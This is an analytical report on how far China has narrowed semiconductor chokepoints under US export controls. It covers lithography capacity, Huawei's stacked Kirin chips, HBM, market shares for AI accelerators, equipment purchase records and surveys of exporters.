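China has several hundred immersion DUV machines, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres. They judge that this fleet can almost certainly print the 1.6 million logic dies that Huawei wants for its AI processors in 2026. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. An AI processor may contain more than one, so 1.6 million dies could mean considerably fewer processors.

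Fedasiuk and Torres start with the roughly 90 immersion machines that Chinese companies probably bought from ASML in 2024. Each can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, or about 2.4 million a year if it runs nonstop. A 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and a fab must repeat the dozen or so most critical ones two to four times. They estimate that Chinese fabs therefore use one and a half to two times as many immersion-machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. They conclude that the 90 machines could support several million 7 nm wafers a year.

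That total is an upper limit, because real machines stop for maintenance and many of those in China make older chips. At 92 to 116 exposures per wafer, 90 machines running without a break could process about two million wafers, or more if older machines handled the easier layers. Huawei's target of 1.6 million good dies would require 100,000 wafers, about a twentieth of that number, if each wafer holds 80 large AI dies and only one in five works. Even if the two-million estimate were ten times too high, the machines could still process enough wafers to meet the target.

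The number of lithography machines is thus probably not what limits China's output of AI chips in 2026. Yield, the supply of HBM, packaging and the other tools in the fab are more likely limits. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's current output at only 1–2% of the US-led industry's capacity, even though they want Washington to restrict DUV sales and servicing and so have a reason to emphasise what the machines could do.

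Cost remains a serious weakness. A March 2025 report that Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimated that SMIC's planned 5 nm process would cost 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. If the extra cost is per wafer and TSMC's yield is 80%, each working SMIC chip would cost nearly six times as much as a TSMC one. Huawei may accept that because it cannot buy from TSMC. But the estimate predates volume production of N+3, and SMIC may have improved since.

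### Chinese lithography machines

SMIC's chips show how well its engineers use foreign machines, but they are little evidence of whether China can build its own. ASML makes about 90% of the world's immersion DUV machines. These need specialised maintenance about every six months, and in China ASML's staff often do it. If the Dutch government banned servicing and Chinese engineers could not take over, a fab could lose output even if it kept all its machines.

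SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion machine since at least September 2025. Its makers designed it for 28 nm chips, but American Enterprise Institute researchers report that SMIC is trying to make 7 nm chips with it by using repeated exposures. If it proved reliable, it would be a large advance on the 90 nm machine that was China's best in 2018. But this is a trial in one fab, and Chinese suppliers are still far from meeting the demand of an industry that has been buying dozens of immersion machines a year.

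Chinese scientists have also built a prototype EUV machine at a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, according to CSIS. Former ASML engineers reportedly assembled it with parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. But a commercial machine would need Chinese suppliers for those parts and would have to print wafers accurately for months. In June 2026 TrendForce still called lithography the main barrier to self-sufficiency in advanced chips.

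### LogicFolding

Huawei is working around its lack of EUV by stacking two pieces of silicon, so that a chip can hold more transistors without shrinking them. It announced this technique, LogicFolding, at a conference in Shanghai in late May 2026. On a flat chip, a signal may have to travel a long way between two parts of a circuit. Huawei puts those parts one above the other and joins them with very short vertical connections, which saves time and energy. In its roadmap, Huawei promises a density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

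On 1 October Huawei launched the Mate 90 Pro Max, which costs 9,499 yuan (about $1,400) and contains the Kirin 9050 Pro, the first LogicFolding chip on sale. The cheaper Mate 90 models use the Kirin 9030 and 9035, according to Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*. 凤凰网科技's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026) reported that by 10 November Huawei had also put the Kirin 9050 Pro in two other expensive phones and promised more.

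Independent teardowns confirm the stacking. Photographs published by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights show two dies of equal size, each about 121 square millimetres, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Reviewers at Geekerwan had a laboratory cut a chip open and concluded that SMIC makes the upper die on N+3 and the lower one on the older N+2, although neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

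The reports disagree somewhat about how much logic Huawei has folded across the two dies. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes the lower die as mostly cache (fast memory for data in frequent use) and input-output circuits. That would make the design similar to one that the American company AMD already sells, in which a layer of cache sits above or below the processor. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) notes the resemblance but says that Huawei's connections are much denser and that each major block of the chip spans both dies, with the calculating circuits above and their cache directly below. The two accounts are compatible, because Huawei has split its processor cores between the dies but put most of the logic in the upper one.

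Huawei's figure for density needs more care. It puts the Kirin 9050 Pro at about 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the Kirin 9030 Pro, a rise of 53.5%. But it appears to count the transistors in both dies and divide by the area of one. Spread over all the silicon, 238 million becomes 119 million, less than in the older chip. Huawei has fitted about half as many transistors again into the same footprint by using twice as much silicon. (Its figures also run higher than Ahmad and Wagner's because it counts transistors differently.)

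Foreign companies can stack chips too. Ahmad and Wagner applied Huawei's method to AMD's MI450X, an AI processor with one TSMC die on top of another, and got a theoretical 460 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026. Huawei's roadmap reaches 295 million in 2031. LogicFolding may help Huawei make up for weak lithography, but competitors that have both stacking and stronger lithography keep an advantage.

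Huawei's claimed energy savings are large but inconsistent. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had cut the power use of the chip's AI circuits by 66%, its graphics by 58% and its fastest cores by 41%. In November Huawei instead claimed energy efficiency gains of 66%, 45% and 41%. Cutting power by 66% for the same work would nearly triple efficiency, while a 66% gain in efficiency would cut power by only about 40%. Huawei may have changed its tests or its wording, so the savings are uncertain until reviewers measure them.

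Bernstein, an investment research firm, called the chip an underestimated breakthrough and judged that it had narrowed Huawei's gap with Apple from about four years to three. The firm also warned about yield and heat. A flaw in either die can waste both, and heat escapes less easily from a stack. Those problems would be worse in an AI processor, which can use hundreds of watts, while a phone chip uses a few. LogicFolding has so far appeared only in expensive phones.

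### Inspection, design software and materials

There is little evidence that the chokepoint in inspection tools has narrowed. TrendForce does not include them among the Chinese tools that have progressed the most, and KLA and other foreign companies still lead the market. SMIC's methods make inspection more important because each extra pass has to line up with the ones before it. Ahmad and Wagner concluded that N+3 falls short of TSMC's N6 in process maturity. Poor access to measuring equipment may be one reason, but less production experience would have the same effect.

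Chinese design software has advanced further. Since losing access to the main American design tools, Huawei has designed at least four phone processors for SMIC to manufacture and sold all four in volume. These chips are better evidence than a software launch, because a serious error in the design tools would have shown up in them. But Huawei has exceptional resources, and smaller designers may not be able to do the same.

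The Kirin 9030 also suggests that Huawei still has fewer design options than TSMC's customers. Engineers assemble chips from libraries of standard building blocks. TSMC's N6 process has one library that saves space and another that runs faster, so designers can choose the right block for each part of a chip. Ahmad and Wagner found only one library in the Kirin 9030. They suggest the likely reasons are China's smaller range of design software and SMIC's smaller customer base.

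Researchers at Peking University have since announced a prototype tool for laying out LogicFolding chips, but it would replace only a small part of what Cadence or Synopsys sells. Most other Chinese companies can still buy American design software for older chips, so they have less reason to switch.

Chinese researchers have done plenty of work on photoresist, but there is little sign of production for advanced chips. In November 2025 scientists at Peking University used an electron microscope technique to see for the first time how photoresist molecules tangle together in liquid. The finding could help fabs reduce defects, but it is not a new photoresist they can buy. In January 2026 the government of Zhejiang province set five-year targets that included homegrown photoresists, specialty gases and high-purity metals for deposition, which suggests that Chinese suppliers did not yet meet the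 industry's needs.

US export controls largely exclude materials, so China's slow progress in photoresist fits the incentive effect. But photoresist is also very hard to make, so it would probably have lagged anyway.

### Memory

China is much stronger in ordinary memory than in HBM. CXMT sells DRAM on a large scale, and its chips are good enough for an expensive phone. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT memory, packaged in November 2025, in some Mate 80 Pro Max phones and Samsung memory in others.

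CXMT's chips store about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre, which matches the generation other manufacturers call 1z. The Samsung chips Ahmad and Wagner identified in a sister model belong to the next generation, 1a, which Samsung has made in volume since 2022, so CXMT was at least one generation and about three years behind Samsung in late 2025. Phone buyers might not notice the difference, but a less dense chip needs more silicon for the same capacity and usually costs more to make.

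The other large Chinese memory company, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), makes flash memory, which keeps files when the power is off. Phones and data centres use flash, but it is far too slow to replace HBM.

To make HBM, a manufacturer has to produce good DRAM dies, thin them, run thousands of vertical connections through each one and bond them in a stack of sometimes 12 or more. If each layer bonds correctly 98% of the time, about 78% of 12-layer stacks work. At 90%, only 28% do, so a company can be good at every step and still waste most of its output.

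American Enterprise Institute researchers name memory, logic dies and packaging as Huawei's three bottlenecks. They draw on a September 2025 study in which SemiAnalysis called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) "the bottleneck" in the production of Huawei's Ascend processors. That evidence is over a year old, and CXMT has since become rich enough to invest heavily. Ng (2026) reports in *After a blockbuster IPO, can China’s memory chipmaker CXMT compete globally* that analysts regard memory as China's most realistic chance of narrowing the semiconductor gap. But strong sales of ordinary DRAM are not evidence that CXMT can supply HBM in the quantity and quality Huawei needs.

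### AI processors

Chinese companies' share of their home market for AI processors has risen faster than their share of any other input. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of that market before the controls (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). In 2025 Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of about 4 million AI accelerator cards, according to the research firm IDC (*Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

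TrendForce projected early in 2026 that the domestic share would reach 50% that year. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that it had passed that mark. IDC's count for the first half of 2026 is more detailed, and 凤凰网科技's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) gives these shares of units shipped:

| Supplier | Share, January–June 2026 |
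|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% |
| Huawei | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |
| Others | 19% |

The five named Chinese companies together had 47%. The remaining 19% includes smaller Chinese suppliers and any other foreign ones, such as AMD, so the domestic share was between 47% and 66%. TrendForce's forecast of 50% was reasonable.

*Китайские компании почти полностью вытеснили AMD и Nvidia* (MPAK, 2026) reports a newer and much bolder TrendForce forecast, in which Nvidia and AMD fall to 10% of China's AI chip market in 2026, leaving about 90% for Chinese companies. This is hard to reconcile with IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in the first six months, which is already 17% of a 4-million-unit market. Even if Nvidia sold no more this year and AMD sold none at all, Chinese buyers would have to take 6.8 million units for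 that number to be only 10% of the year's total. TrendForce may be measuring something else, since its own August article discusses "high-end" AI servers. The two figures should not be joined into a trend.

A rising share does not require better Chinese chips. Suppose China buys 80 foreign processors and 20 domestic ones, and a domestic one does half as much work. The United States then blocks most of the foreign chips, and Chinese factories can replace only some of them:

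| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign processors | 80 | 20 |
| Domestic processors | 20 | 30 |
| Domestic share of units | 20% | 60% |
| Total computing power | 90 | 35 |

Chinese chipmakers gain customers as the domestic share triples, but those customers are worse off because the computing power China can buy that year falls by 61%.

According to IDC, Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% from a year earlier, a loss of about 530,000 units. Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, which offset about half of Nvidia's loss. Nine of the 11 Chinese companies that IDC tracks increased their shipments, so others filled more of the gap. The whole market was about 2 million units, no more than the average half-year of 2025, while demand for AI computing was growing rapidly in the rest of the world.

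Unit counts also don't reflect differences in processor performance. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, which it compares to Nvidia's slowed-down H20. Tom's Hardware, an American technology site, put Chinese data-centre AI chips five to ten years behind those of Nvidia and AMD. This is a rough estimate, but it is consistent with Li's finding that Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models. Chinese chips can more easily replace Nvidia's for running finished models, which often requires fewer processors working closely together.

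A Chinese brand also doesn't prove that an accelerator was made in China. BTW Media, citing IDC data, reported that Huawei shipped 812,000 accelerators in 2025, about half of the total for Chinese brands. American Enterprise Institute researchers say that most of Huawei's 2025 processors used dies from a stockpile that TSMC had made in Taiwan. If at least half did, Chinese factories supplied no more than about 31% of the market that year, compared with Chinese brands' 41% share. As the stockpile runs out, Huawei's shipments will become a better measure of SMIC's production. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, which is an encouraging sign for China, although some of those may also have contained TSMC dies.

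Beijing has also pushed up the domestic share. By the time Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, Chinese officials were encouraging companies to buy domestic chips and, CSIS reports, to avoid American ones "unless absolutely necessary". Chinese companies still took 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in six months, despite obstacles from both governments. That is strong evidence against TechRadar's suggestion that China may no longer need US hardware.

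### The state of each chokepoint in late 2026

| Input | State | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Furnaces for 28 nm chips | Largely removed | Naura reportedly supplies 60% of those for SMIC's 28 nm production |
| Etching, deposition and cleaning tools | Narrowed | Chinese firms have 40% of the home market in etching and deposition, probably mostly for older processes |
| DUV lithography machines | Still binding | SMIC is testing a Chinese immersion machine but relies on ASML's for production |
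| EUV lithography machines | Still binding | One prototype, reportedly built with parts from old ASML machines |
| Making advanced logic chips | Narrowed | SMIC's N+3 matches the density of TSMC's N6, at higher cost, and trails 5 nm processes |
| Inspection tools | Still binding (thin evidence) | Foreign firms lead, and TrendForce does not list these tools among China's main gains |
| Design software | Narrowed | Huawei sells chips designed without current American tools, but China has no full replacement for them |
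| Advanced photoresist | Still binding | Japanese firms dominate, and Chinese progress is mostly in research and official targets |
| Ordinary DRAM | Narrowed | CXMT supplies flagship phones, about three years behind Samsung |
| High-bandwidth memory | Still binding | SemiAnalysis called it the bottleneck for Huawei's AI processors in September 2025 |
| AI processors | Narrowed | Chinese brands had 47–66% of units in early 2026, but Nvidia leads in training advanced models |

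## Purchase records: how much still comes from abroad

Chinese chipmakers spent far more on foreign equipment in 2024 than in 2022, the year Washington imposed its broad controls. Because the whole market was growing, Chinese toolmakers could have gained share even as foreign sales rose. If Chinese fabs doubled their spending on equipment from 100 to 200 while the domestic share rose from 10% to 25%, Chinese toolmakers' sales would increase from 10 to 50, and foreign toolmakers' sales would still increase from 90 to 150. But the purchase records show how heavily China's progress has relied on machines it can't yet make.

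### The House investigation

The most detailed records come from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which published *Selling the Forges of the Future* in October 2025. The committee obtained sales figures from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. These five companies hold 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment. The figures cover 2022 to 2024 and the first months of 2025.

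The committee found that China spent $38 billion on the five companies' products and services in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. China's share of their worldwide sales rose from about 25% to 39%. By these figures, sales to China grew by about $15 billion while sales to all other countries fell by about $9 billion. Weak demand elsewhere therefore explains part of the rise in China's share, but not the rise in its spending.

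The total is approximate because it combines financial years that end in different months, and because the committee took the companies' figures as accurate. It also covers all chip factories in China, which would include those of foreign companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix. But Chinese state-owned companies accounted for 69% of the five toolmakers' 2024 sales in China, so foreign-owned factories can't have been the main buyers.

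### Sales to restricted companies

The committee called a Chinese company "restricted" if it, or a known parent or affiliate, was on the Entity List, on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, or on a Treasury list that limits American investment. Only the Entity List imposes export licence requirements. Selling to a restricted company was therefore often legal, and the committee did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

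Between 2022 and 2024, four of the five toolmakers earned 45% of their Chinese revenue from companies that were restricted by February 2025. But Washington listed several of these companies only in December 2024, after most of the sales. Sales to companies that were already restricted when they bought are the better measure of what the restrictions failed to stop. These were much smaller, at about $5 billion for all five toolmakers in 2024, or 13% of China's spending.

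Between 2022 and 2024, the three American companies' sales to already restricted buyers fell by 56%, to $786 million, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion. Part of that increase came from buyers being added to the lists. For example, the US added the memory maker YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, so its purchases counted as restricted in 2023 but not for most of 2022. The American companies' sales fell even though the same additions should have raised them.

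The US government approved some of the American sales. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. The committee thinks the approved exports were very likely not advanced equipment.

### Sales in 2025 and 2026

Some toolmakers' sales to China have since fallen from their peak but remain large. Applied Materials (2025) reported Chinese revenue of $8.53 billion for the financial year to October 2025, down 16% from $10.12 billion a year earlier. China's share of its revenue peaked at 45% in the quarter to January 2024, according to Asianet Newsable. The company's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, told investors that several trade rule changes had shrunk the part of the Chinese market it could serve, according to a call transcript from MarketBeat (2025).

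The decline then levelled off. Applied Materials earned $2.51 billion in China in the quarter to July 2026, almost the same as a year earlier, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026). China's share of revenue still fell from 35% to 28% because sales to the rest of the world grew by 39%. The falling share therefore doesn't show that Chinese fabs were abandoning American tools.

Lam Research expected new US restrictions to cost it about $600 million in Chinese revenue in 2026 and to bring China's share of its total revenue below 30%, according to a summary of its results call in Alpha Spread's *Lam Research Corp*. Lam made the forecast shortly after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. BIS soon suspended the rule, so the actual loss may have been smaller.

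ASML's sales to China rose by 109% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and China's share of its machine sales rose from 14% to 23%, according to 愛傳媒's *ASML對陸設備銷售暴增109％ 美國加碼出口管制難阻中國半導體擴產* (2026). One quarter is a poor guide because a few deliveries of expensive machines can change the total. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its 2026 revenue of at least €44 billion, or roughly €8.8 billion including services. In 2024 China provided 36%, or about €10.2 billion on the same basis. Chinese spending at ASML is therefore on course to be about 14% lower than in 2024. China's share has fallen much further, largely because ASML's customers elsewhere are buying more EUV machines, which Chinese fabs cannot get.

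### Why purchases rose

Chinese fabs may have been stockpiling machines before governments banned them. ASML's sales offer good evidence of this. The House committee's figures show China's share of the machines ASML sold, counted in units:

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry DUV | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

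In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports to China of ASML's three most advanced immersion models. Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero. Orders for the older NXT:1980i, which most Chinese fabs could still buy, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. That increase fits a rush to buy before further restrictions, as do the peak in Applied Materials' Chinese share at the start of 2024 and the fall in sales that followed.

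But China was also building many factories for older chips, which the controls largely permit. Purchases of dry machines support this explanation. These machines, which have no water between the lens and the wafer, print coarser features and mainly suit older chips or the easier layers of advanced ones. Buyers who feared new controls would have been in less of a hurry to get them, yet China's share rose from 36% to 64%. Even the NXT:1980i is useful for 28 nm chips, so stockpiling may not explain the whole jump in orders for it.

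Differences between national rules explain a smaller part of the surge. An American toolmaker needs a licence to sell controlled equipment to most restricted Chinese companies, while ASML and Tokyo Electron usually do not need one from Washington. The Dutch and Japanese governments introduced similar controls on certain advanced machines, but did not match the US restrictions on named companies. If the two companies' combined sales to already restricted companies more than tripled to $4.21 billion, they rose by between $2.8 billion and $4.2 billion, or roughly a fifth to just over a quarter of the $15 billion rise in China's total spending. Much of that increase was also in lithography equipment, where ASML has no American competitor. Tokyo Electron's sales are a better test of whether restricted buyers switched suppliers, because it competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research.

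These explanations predict different patterns in the toolmakers' order books and in what Chinese fabs did with the machines:

| Explanation | Orders | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling | A rush for the models most likely to be banned next, without the other tools a production line needs | Machines sit unused, and later orders fall below normal |
| Expansion in older chips | A balanced set of tools, mainly for older processes | Output of older chips rises once the fabs open |
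| Differences between national rules | Restricted buyers replace American tools with similar Japanese ones | Sales move between countries, with little change in the total |

To separate them, researchers would need each machine's model, buyer, delivery date and first day of production. The toolmakers probably have most of this information, since they install and service the machines. The House committee collected some customer data but published mainly totals. Orders for spare parts would also help, since a fab that buys several years' worth, rather than an amount in proportion to its output, is probably preparing for a ban.

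The 2026 sales suggest that expansion has become more important. In July ASML attributed the extra Chinese demand mainly to domestic makers of logic chips, according to Eastmoney's *ASML预计2026年中国市场净销售额占比约20%* (2026). Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) reports that ASML also expects new fab construction to support demand in 2027 and beyond. Stockpiling may also have continued, because Congress was considering a bill to restrict more DUV machines.

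### More Chinese chips from foreign machines

Buying foreign machines can reduce China's need for imported chips without reducing its dependence on foreign machines. Suppose a Chinese fab has 40 foreign lithography machines and buys ten more. If it has enough of everything else, it can make 25% more chips, and its customers can import fewer. A ban on further machine sales would stop the fab from expanding long before it stopped production.

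After its tools arrive, a fab still depends on the toolmakers for parts, repairs and upgrades. The $38 billion that China spent in 2024 includes this support.

Chinese-made tools can also contain foreign chokepoints. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, according to the House committee. Even ASML relies on a single supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany, for the lenses and mirrors in its machines, and Chinese lithography companies lack optics of that quality. If foreign parts make up 40% of the cost of Chinese tools, a fab that raises the domestic share of its equipment from 10% to 25% raises the Chinese content only from 6% to 15%. Localisation estimates based on the toolmaker's nationality would not account for this difference.

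China's 2015 roadmap for Made in China 2025 set targets of domestic immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. When the committee published its findings in October 2025, China had no commercially viable machine of either type.

### The wider AI industry

In *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, issued on 16 April 2026, the House Select Committee on China extended its argument from chipmaking equipment to AI as a whole. It found that China's AI progress still depends on Western supply and concluded that the country "could not field a competitive AI industry" without imported chipmaking equipment, imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM), remote access to restricted American chips, and capabilities that the committee accuses Chinese companies of stealing from American AI models.

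The 2026 report's evidence is strongest on physical inputs. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported that CXMT had not reached mass production of HBM, which left China with almost no domestic supply. Chinese chip designers still relied on Western design software, and most Chinese AI companies depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its processors, while about a dozen Chinese chipmakers offered incompatible alternatives. A company that replaces its Nvidia processors may therefore have to rewrite much of its software, and market shares for chips do not reflect this work.

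The committee also cited reports that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was using about 36,000 of Nvidia's advanced B200 chips in Malaysia. US rules did not prohibit such remote use at the time, but the November 2026 rule requires a licence for it. Figures for China's market would not include these chips, so the Chinese brands' share of that market overstates how much of Chinese companies' computing power comes from Chinese chips.

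The committee wrote that SMIC had yet to make advanced logic chips at production volume, but Huawei has sold phones with SMIC's 7 nm-class chips for years. The claim is more defensible for 5 nm chips. The committee also described the rise from 26% to 70% as growth in China's share of ASML's DUV sales, but its earlier report shows that these figures cover only immersion machines and count units rather than revenue.

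The committee wants Congress to tighten the controls, so it has a reason to stress China's dependence. Its conclusion about what China could not do without foreign supplies also goes beyond its evidence. Purchases show only what Chinese companies chose when foreign goods were available, and the companies would presumably manage with inferior substitutes for some of those goods. But Nvidia's large Chinese sales in early 2026 support the narrower finding that Chinese AI companies still rely on American chips.

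### Restricted chips that reach China

Some of the foreign chips in China are ones the US government has tried to keep out. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade through public records, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching Chinese buyers, including universities. It identified about $15 million worth, in records covering different periods between 2023 and January 2026. That is less than 1% of the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products that Nvidia shipped in one quarter of 2026.

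C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available records. The figures are good evidence that the trade exists, but they don't measure its size. They also suggest that some buyers will go to considerable trouble to get Nvidia's chips, probably because Chinese chips don't meet their needs.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. He also said Nvidia had complied with the export controls, according to Newsweek. Nvidia knows its customers better than outside researchers do, but his testimony doesn't estimate the quantity smuggled either.

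Smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad weaken the controls' deprivation effect. They may also weaken the incentive effect, since a company that can get Nvidia's processors has less need to help a Chinese supplier improve.

### What the purchases imply about the cause

If China made its gains with foreign goods it could still buy, those gains are weak evidence that losing access to foreign goods caused them. SMIC's advanced chips are the clearest case, because SMIC prints them with ASML's machines. When the Netherlands restricted ASML's best immersion models, Chinese fabs mostly turned to ASML's next-best model. The trade data on European and Japanese equipment showed the same preference.

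China has also expanded most where it could buy machines freely. The House committee found that advanced logic capacity grew only to a limited extent after SMIC was put on the Entity List in 2020 and broader rules were introduced in 2022, while China gained market share in older chips. China has been unable to buy any EUV machines and has one reported prototype. If denial were the main source of progress, one would expect China to have advanced most where restrictions were tightest. However, the most restricted technologies are also the hardest to make, so China would probably have made the slowest progress in them under any rules.

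The best reply is that access to foreign tools can help China replace them. Engineers need a working production line to test a new Chinese tool, and foreign machines make up the rest of that line. Suppose a process has 20 steps, and each step spoils 1% of chips with a foreign tool but 10% with a new Chinese one. With foreign tools throughout, 82% of chips survive. If the fab tries a Chinese tool at one step, 74% survive, a loss it may accept to develop a second supplier. If it has to use Chinese tools at every step, only 12% survive.

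In arguing for stricter controls, the House committee similarly warns that when Washington restricts only a few tools, Chinese companies can concentrate on replacing those and then move on to others, learning from busy fabs as they go. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, has likewise said that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better." Even as foreign sales grew, Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, according to estimates the committee cites.

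On this view, the threat of losing foreign tools may have helped Chinese suppliers more than the actual loss did. A fab that can still buy from Applied Materials but fears a ban has a reason to try a Chinese tool and a production line good enough to try it on. But continued access also makes developing substitutes less urgent. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued in October 2026 that Chinese customers have no particularly strong motive to develop them while they can buy ASML's machines.

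Sales totals can't show whether US controls or Chinese policy had the stronger influence, but fabs' records of tool trials could help. If fabs began testing Chinese tools soon after Washington restricted or threatened to restrict the foreign equivalents, and did so less often for other tools, the controls probably prompted the trials. If testing increased for all types of tool when Beijing began requiring new fabs to buy domestic equipment, Chinese policy would be the more likely cause.

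## What exporters and Chinese companies say

Sales figures show that a customer changed supplier but rarely why. American exporters and Chinese buyers can explain the change, but both have reasons to slant their accounts, because the exporters want looser controls and Chinese companies gain from appearing independent of American technology.

### The survey of delayed licences

The US-China Business Council, a Washington association of around 270 American companies that do business with China, surveyed its members about export licensing in July 2026 and published the results in August. Only 31 companies answered, mainly from technology, manufacturing, energy and healthcare. Zheng reports in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* that 82% of companies had licences pending for items with "comparable alternatives from non-US suppliers".

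The council did not publish the number of companies behind this figure. It gives a total of 21 answers for another question, but no whole number out of 21, or out of 31, rounds to 82%. Nine out of 11 does, and a base of 11 also fits the other percentages in that part of the survey:

| Answer | Share | Companies, if 11 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable product available from a non-US supplier | 82% | 9 |
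| – from both Chinese and other foreign suppliers | 64% | 7 |
| – from a Chinese supplier only | 9% | 1 |
| – from another foreign supplier only | 9% | 1 |
| Lost sales to Chinese competitors | 73% | 8 |
| Lost sales to other foreign competitors | 55% | 6 |
| Lost at least tens of millions of dollars | 36% | 4 |

The percentages would also fit a sample of 22 companies, but only if all these counts happened to be even, so the 82% almost certainly means nine of 11 companies. One different answer would have changed it by nine percentage points. Even if the 11 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 98%.

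Members chose whether to answer, so the respondents were not a random sample. Suppose half of all members with pending licences have a comparable foreign rival. If those companies are four times as likely to answer as the others, because they could lose a customer if a licence is delayed, they will give 80% of the answers.

In the Foreign Policy In Focus article *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*, Khalid (2026) describes the 82% as companies whose foreign rivals were "standing by to take the order". The council reported only that comparable products existed. A rival may have no spare capacity, or its product may need months of testing. Khalid also applies the figure to "four out of five pending applications", but the council counted companies, regardless of how many applications each had.

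The eight companies that lost sales to Chinese competitors are better evidence that substitution happens. A customer who does not know when or whether an American licence will arrive has good reason to try another supplier. According to Zheng, the average licence processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025, and some respondents had been waiting for more than a year. But the survey does not identify the products, so it is unclear whether any of the lost sales involved a chokepoint.

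Khalid, citing the Japan Times, gives the example of Samsung and SK Hynix. In 2025 Washington revoked the status that had let the two South Korean companies bring American chipmaking tools into their Chinese factories without a licence for each shipment, and later gave them annual licences instead. By August 2026 both were testing tools from China's AMEC, partly in case Washington cut off spare parts for their American machines. Neither had decided to use the Chinese tools on a large scale. This is the incentive effect at an early stage, in companies that could still buy American equipment.

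### Other surveys of exporters

A similar survey, CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, also had 31 substantive responses. Three industry associations, two of them for the chip industry, sent it to their members between January and March 2026, and about two-thirds of the respondents were semiconductor companies. Of those who answered, 88% said foreign competitors made comparable products, and 65% said some of those competitors were based in China. More than half said they had lost business because of licensing delays.

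CSIS warns that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, and that its data cannot separate delays for China from delays for allied countries. CSIS also asked whether foreign competitors faced comparable controls, and 39% said they did. Those companies' customers might find a comparable foreign product no easier to get. The two surveys may not be independent, since a large American technology exporter could have answered both.

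*Member Survey 2026* (Kyle Sullivan, 2026), the Business Council's larger annual survey, reports 175 responses from February and March. US export controls and sanctions had affected 46% of the 159 members who answered a question about them. Of the 72 members who described the main effects, 44 (61%) had lost sales to Chinese competitors. Those 44 companies are about 28% of the 159, which is a better guide to how common such losses are among members than the 73% in the July survey.

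The 61% was five points higher than in 2025, when 130 members took part in the survey, according to Fortune (2025). Five points is about four companies out of 72, too few to establish a trend. The percentage reporting lost market share in China fell nine points, to 50%.

The council concluded that the controls were failing to deny China access to US technologies. Lost sales cannot show this, because an exporter loses the sale whether the customer finds an equal product or settles for a worse one. In the same survey, 62% of members said their Chinese competitors were behind them in product quality, and only 9% said the competitors were ahead. The council also pointed out that China's direct imports of American chipmaking equipment fell by more than 34% in 2025, while imports from Singapore and Malaysia surged. But the Nikkei article it cites is about China buying American tools through Southeast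 Asia, so American companies probably kept some of that business.

The American Chamber of Commerce in China received 368 responses in October and November 2025 to the survey for its *2026 China Business Climate Survey Report* (2026). Of the companies affected by export controls, 65% reported higher compliance and operating costs, and 38% were changing their supply chains or planning to. The chamber did not ask them whether a rival could fill their orders. Its questions also covered Chinese controls, such as those on rare earths, so these figures do not measure the effect of US rules alone.

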